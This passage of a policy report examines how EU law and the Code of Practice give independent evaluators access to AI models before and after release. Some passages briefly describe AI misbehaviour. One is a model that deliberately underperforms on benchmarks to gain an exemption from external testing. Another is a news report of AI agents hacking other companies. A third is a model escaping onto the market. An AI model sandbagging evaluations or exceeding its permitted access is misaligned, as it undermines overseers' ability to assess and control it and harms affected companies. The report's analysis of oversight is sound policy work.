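| Harmonised standard | European standards bodies, at the Commission's request | Presumption that a developer complies | The Commission's published requests cover high-risk AI systems, not general-purpose models |
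| Article 92 | The Commission, in each request for access | Developer risks a fine if it refuses | Power and detailed rules in force; the Commission was building its own test environments in September |

### The Code of Practice

In the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, the terms for evaluators are in the safety and security chapter, which Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote. In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the nine chairs and vice-chairs describe themselves as independent experts with experience in industry, academia and policymaking, appointed by the Commission to lead the drafting.

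Developers, academics and civil society groups commented on the drafts, and developers also had separate workshops with the chairs. The experts who wrote the Code had a reason to make it acceptable to the largest developers, because it binds only companies that sign it. In April 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 28 signatories, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta was not on the list.

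Before a signatory puts a model on the EU market, it must normally have independent external evaluators test the model for systemic risks. The signatory must give these evaluators "adequate access, information, time, and other resources". An evaluator doesn't count as independent if it depends on the developer for its finances, operations or management. The AI Office could therefore question the independence of an evaluator that earns most of its fees from one developer or relies on the developer's free computing credits.

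Under the Code, adequate access includes, "as appropriate", a model's activations, gradients, logits and raw reasoning, and the version with the fewest safeguards. This list covers many of the functions that evaluators ask for, but a developer has to provide each one only where appropriate. The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues match their three access levels to these three terms.

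The choice among the terms matters because "best practice" means what developers accept as the best available method. A developer that doesn't let evaluators read gradients can say it follows best practice if no other developer does either. The state of the art is the forefront of research and technology, which may be ahead of what any developer does. A recital in the Code acknowledges that appropriate measures will often have to reach at least the state of the art. This gives the AI Office a good argument against a developer that offers only what its competitors do, but it would have to make that argument case by case.

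The Code is more definite about time, giving at least 20 business days as an example of a period that suits most risks and methods. OpenAI has signed the Code, and SecureBio had four days with Astra to test for biological risks, which the Code requires every signatory to assess. OpenAI could reply that 20 days is only an example, or that another evaluator had longer for the same risk. The AI Office could check whether another evaluator had longer, because signatories must report to it what access and resources their evaluators received. Evaluators may instead send it this information directly.

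Signatories need not use external evaluators in two cases. One is when a model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The new model must score no higher on suitable benchmarks, apart from minor gains, and the developer must foresee no materially different way for it to cause harm. This spares evaluators from repeating their work on small updates, though a model that deliberately did badly on the benchmarks could in principle be wrongly exempted.

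The exemption also covers a developer that searches early but still can't appoint a qualified evaluator. The Code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of such a search. The developer may still release the model, but it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable. With only a few dozen evaluators in the world, a developer could search in good faith and find no one. The search could also fail because the developer offered five days of black-box access and no good evaluator wanted the job. The developer has to justify its use of the exemption to the AI Office, which should ask what terms the developer offered.

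### Access after release

The Code's terms for evaluators who test a model already on the market are stronger in some respects. A signatory must give an adequate number of these evaluators free access to its most capable released version, the version with the fewest safeguards, and the raw reasoning of both where available. It must also publish its criteria for choosing among applicants. The exemption for similarly safe models applies here too.

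The developer may not train its models on these evaluators' tests without permission. It also promises no "legal or technical retaliation" for their testing or publications if the evaluators follow rules on security, user data and disclosure. It may not delay publication for more than 30 business days after learning of the findings, except in unusual cases, such as when publishing would materially increase the risk.

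These protections would have helped with some of the problems evaluators reported in 2026. A developer that cut off an evaluator's account after a critical report would break its promise. But it could still decline to invite that evaluator to test the next model before release, since the ban on legal and technical retaliation doesn't clearly cover this.

The Code has no such deadline for publishing the results of tests done before release. It says developers should pass the external reports to the AI Office in a way that lets evaluators keep control over publication, but only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. A contract that required the developer's approval for publication could therefore keep a report from the public. The AI Office would at least see the developer's own results, because signatories must give it unredacted reports on each model, except where national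 security law requires redactions.

Signing the Code gives a developer a simpler way to demonstrate compliance. The Commission promises signatories less administrative work and more legal certainty than other methods would give them. However, the Code states that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. Of the four grades of legal force, the Code's comes closest to the American rule that treats conformity as evidence. A company that hasn't signed must demonstrate compliance with the Act in another way, and could argue that its own staff had tested the model thoroughly enough.

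### Harmonised standards

The EU has already recognised three private bodies, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, that could write a stronger access standard. They draft European standards for many kinds of product. EU legislation names them, whereas the CFPB invited American bodies to apply for recognition. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains how the three bodies turn a legal duty into a "harmonised" standard.

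1. The Commission sends the bodies a request that identifies the legal requirements the standard should cover.
2. The bodies' committees draft the standard. Commission officials attend the meetings as observers and can point out problems, but they don't write the text.
3. The bodies adopt and publish the standard.
4. The Commission reviews its substance. If the standard accurately reflects the law, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

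Only the last step creates a presumption of conformity, which a public authority can rebut. The Commission can refuse to publish a reference to a standard that falls short of the law, whereas the CFPB didn't judge the content of FDX's standards.

The Act's original provision on standards, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 40*, extends the presumption of conformity to general-purpose models. But the ten subjects on which the Commission had requested AI standards by May 2026 concern high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The subjects include risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity, but not evaluators' access to general-purpose models. CEN and CENELEC set up their joint AI committee in June 2021 and expected to publish their first harmonised standards for the Act in 2026, so requesting an access standard would probably not help evaluators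 soon.

Developers might also object that a standard written in response to a request can't add a duty to admit outside evaluators, since the Act can be read as allowing developers to test their own models. The Commission could answer that a developer can't competently assess some risks without outside help. But if the standard covered only test methods, a developer that followed it could gain the presumption of conformity without admitting anyone. A harmonised standard could then leave evaluators worse off than the Code does, because the AI Office would have to disprove the developer's compliance.

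*Article 41* lets the European Commission write its own terms, called "common specifications", if it has asked the standards bodies for a standard and they refuse, miss the deadline, ignore part of the request or deal inadequately with fundamental rights. It can do so only if it does not expect to publish a reference to a suitable standard within a reasonable time. It then consults an advisory forum and submits the draft to a committee of member states.

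A developer that follows the specifications gets the same presumption as under a harmonised standard. One that doesn't must justify its own solution as at least equivalent. If a suitable harmonised standard appears later, the Commission repeals the specifications on the same subject.

This power resembles a default text, except that the Commission would write it only after the standards bodies had failed. The Commission could get much of the effect of a default known in advance by putting minimum terms in its original request. If the request called for 20 business days and the committee's standard provided only ten, the standard wouldn't comply with the request, and the Commission could step in once the Act's other conditions were met.

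### A demand from the Commission

*Article 92* of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission get access to a model without waiting for a standard or a developer's invitation. The Commission's AI Office can evaluate a model to check whether the developer complies with the Act, if documents and written answers were not enough. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after a warning from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises it. In both cases it must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

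The Commission can request access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Its request must state the legal basis, the reasons, the period for providing access and the possible fines. A developer that fails to provide access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, compared with A$198,000 per notice in Australia.

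The Commission may appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. It sets the purpose and limits of access, as the customer does in open banking. An evaluator that a developer has turned away can't use Article 92 itself, but the Commission could appoint the same people as its experts, provided they are independent of AI developers.

The European Commission has adopted detailed rules on the conduct of evaluations, the selection of experts and the procedure for fines in Implementing Regulation 2026/1755. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, the regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026 and also covers the technical means by which developers must grant access. The law firm CMS noted that the draft would have let the Commission demand model weights and the infrastructure that hosts a model.

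The Commission also needs somewhere to run its tests. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported in September that the Commission was building its own secure test environments and was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them. If the Commission could run a model on its own machines, the developer couldn't watch the tests or secretly substitute a weaker version. But those machines would have to hold the model's weights, which would make them a target for theft.

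Even with these tools, the AI Office would struggle to help the evaluator whose developer allows 50 runs a day and plans to release the model on Friday. Article 92 sets no minimum period for access, so the Office could set a short one, but it would first have to consult the Board and establish one of the two grounds. It is more likely to find out after the release whether the evaluation was adequate.

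### The first requests to developers

The AI Office began with formal written requests for information, sending the first on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Some of the requests covered independent external evaluations, security and the monitoring of released models, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can conduct an evaluation under Article 92.

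In October the requests became part of a dispute about the Act's scope. Constantin's *AI must remain under human direction* (2026) relayed a report that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents had hacked other companies. Some lawyers argue that the Act covers only models on the market, not those still in testing. A Commission official replied that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face (Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*).

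The Commission's reading is broader than the lawyers', but on either reading the AI Office would have trouble getting access to a developer's systems before an internal model had caused harm. The Code has a similar gap. Its signatories promise to assess risks throughout a model's life, but they don't have to involve outsiders in the lighter tests they run during development. They need external evaluators for the full assessment, which they must complete before putting a model on the market and repeat after certain major changes or incidents. A developer could use a powerful model internally for months before that duty arose.

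### The taskforce proposal of 2024

While the Code was being drafted, *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024) proposed a permanent group to write and update evaluation standards. Its members would be technical experts from universities, civil society, audit firms, regulators and governments. The group could sit within the scientific panel, whose members must be independent of industry, or within the Act's advisory forum, which could also admit experts from AI developers. CEN has a permanent seat in the forum, so placing the group there would have linked it to the European standards bodies.

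The taskforce would have had three main jobs.

- It would maintain a list of systemic risks and describe which experiments could show that a model posed each of them.
- It would publish updated standards regularly, for example every 12 months. These would aim to make results accurate within a test, informative about behaviour outside it, reproducible, and easy for different organisations to obtain with their own equipment.
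- It would vet and periodically review outside evaluators, and audit the evaluations done by developers, by other evaluators and by the AI Office.

The taskforce would also have decided how much access was sufficient, in proportion to the risk and the methods a test needed. The proposed forms of access included white-box methods, fine-tuning, models without safeguards, related models and information about training data. Developers would have committed to this arrangement in the Code. The taskforce, rather than the developer, could then have decided whether an evaluator needed a model's raw reasoning for a test.

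Paskov and colleagues saw several ways for the taskforce to fail. It might not match industry salaries, and strict conflict-of-interest rules could rule out many good candidates. The need for consensus could make it too slow. Its standards could create so much work that new evaluators stayed out of the field. They could also persuade people that developers had the risks under control when they didn't. Funding and capture by industry were other risks the paper identified.

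Combining these jobs in one group would also have created conflicts of interest. If audit firms supplied some of the group's members, they would help decide which of their competitors could work in Europe. The group would also audit evaluations that followed its own standards, and might be slow to conclude that a standard was at fault. Separating the vetting of evaluators from the writing of standards would reduce both risks, but would require finding more experts.

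The final safety and security chapter contains no commitment to such a taskforce. It does require evaluations to be internally valid, externally valid and reproducible, which were three of the proposal's four aims. The drafters may not have taken these from the proposal, since all three are ordinary requirements of good research. The scientific panel has started to advise the AI Office, and Commissioner Henna Virkkunen met its members on 9 October 2026 to discuss the incidents with AI agents. But under the Code, developers still make the first decision about what access is appropriate.

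### Vetted researchers under the Digital Services Act

Paskov and colleagues cited an EU precedent for letting an independent body decide who gets access. In the 2022 code of practice on disinformation, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies promised to fund and cooperate with a third-party body that would vet researchers and their proposals. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, gives that job to public authorities instead.

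A researcher who wants internal data from a very large platform or search engine applies to the national regulator responsible for the company, which for many of the biggest platforms is the Irish one. The researcher must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds the work, protect the data and publish the results free of charge. The project must study systemic risks in the EU or the measures against them, and the data must be necessary for it. If the regulator approves the researcher and the application, it sends the platform a reasoned request, which the platform must follow.

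The platform can ask the regulator to change the request only if the platform doesn't have the data or if giving access would seriously endanger security or confidential information, including trade secrets. It must ask within 15 days and propose another way to meet the researcher's need. The regulator then has 15 days to decide.

AI evaluators would benefit from nearly all of these provisions. Under similar rules, a developer that called access to activations unsafe would have to offer an alternative, and a public authority would choose between the two. The detailed rules, which took effect on 29 October 2025, also require platforms to publish an overview of the data they hold. An AI standard could require a similar register of model versions and records.

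The timing suits research on platforms better than tests before a release. One objection and the decision on it can take 30 days, longer than the four weeks an evaluator would need for a 20-day test, and the regulator's review of the application takes additional time. An AI version of the rules could allow evaluators to be approved in advance, so that only disputes about a particular model remained when testing began. It would also have to specify whether commercial evaluators are eligible, since the condition on commercial interests could exclude a firm such as Faculty.

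Early enforcement concerned researchers' right to access public data, a simpler right in the same article of the Digital Services Act that doesn't require a regulator's approval. In October 2025 the Commission reached the preliminary view that Meta and TikTok had made this access too difficult. In December it fined X €120 million for several breaches, including obstructing researchers. X's terms had forbidden eligible researchers from collecting public data themselves.

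The X case shows how slow enforcement can be when a company resists, though it doesn't test the procedure for vetted researchers. The Commission opened proceedings in December 2023, so researchers waited two years for a decision about information that anyone could see on the site. An AI developer would have stronger reasons to resist a request for a model's activations, and the model might be out of date before the case ended.
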